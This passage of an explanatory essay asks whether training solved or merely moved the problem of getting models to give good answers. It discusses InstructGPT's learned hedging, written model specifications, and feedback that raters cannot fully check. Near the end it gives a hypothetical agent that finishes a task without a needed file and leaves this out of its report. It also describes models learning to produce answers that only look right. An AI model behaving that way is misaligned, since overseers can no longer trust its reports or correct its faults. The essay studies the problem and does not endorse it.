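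Much of their improvement came from a better way to pick out features, which suggests that the dictionary already contained useful features and earlier researchers had chosen the wrong ones. Wentworth had expected this kind of difficulty in the 2020 argument. He was also right that each new model needs its own directions, which is one reason prompts are still the usual way to control a model.

### Solved, or moved?

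Users of current chatbots can ask for an explanation of the moon landing and get one. On one reading, training solved the practical problem that Wentworth described, cheaply and almost as quickly as Maxwell had guessed.

The other reading is that training moved the problem from users to the people who decide what a good answer is. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. InstructGPT then sometimes hedged on simple questions, listing several possible answers when one was clearly right. The researchers suspect that the contractors favoured hedged answers and the reward model learned this preference. This is a small-scale version of Wentworth's koala problem, with "answer that sounds humble" replacing "answer that is as confident as the evidence allows".

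Developers now write down much of this specification. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and what to do when instructions conflict. Written rules can define a good answer, but people or other models still have to check whether a particular answer follows them.

The first reading fits requests whose results people can easily judge, such as a summary of a short text. The second fits work that the person giving feedback can't fully check. A model trained on that feedback can learn to produce what looks right, so better ratings are poor evidence that it has learned what people wanted. Cotra's sandwich experiments can measure the difference.

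The difficulty is greater with agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Suppose an agent can't find a file, finishes the task without it and doesn't mention this in its final report. Someone who reads only the report can't tell that anything is missing, so readers' ratings would not reliably correct the fault. A developer can add a standing instruction to report every obstacle, but has to check the agent's work as well as its reports to find out whether the instruction helps.
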